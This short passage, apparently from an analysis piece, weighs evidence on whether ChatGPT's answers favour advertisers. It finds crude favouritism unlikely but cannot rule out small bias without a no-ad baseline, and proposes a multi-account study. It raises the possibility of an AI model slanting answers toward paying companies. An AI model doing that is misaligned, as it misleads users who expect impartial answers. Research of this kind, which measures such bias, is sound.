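The counts of advertisers' names fit OpenAI's promise and make crude favouritism unlikely, at least in the answer above a company's own ad. They can't rule out a small bias, because none of them includes a measure of how often ChatGPT would have named the same companies without ads. Researchers with about 60 accounts could fill much of that gap. Finding out whether commercial goals have influenced ChatGPT's training would require OpenAI's records.
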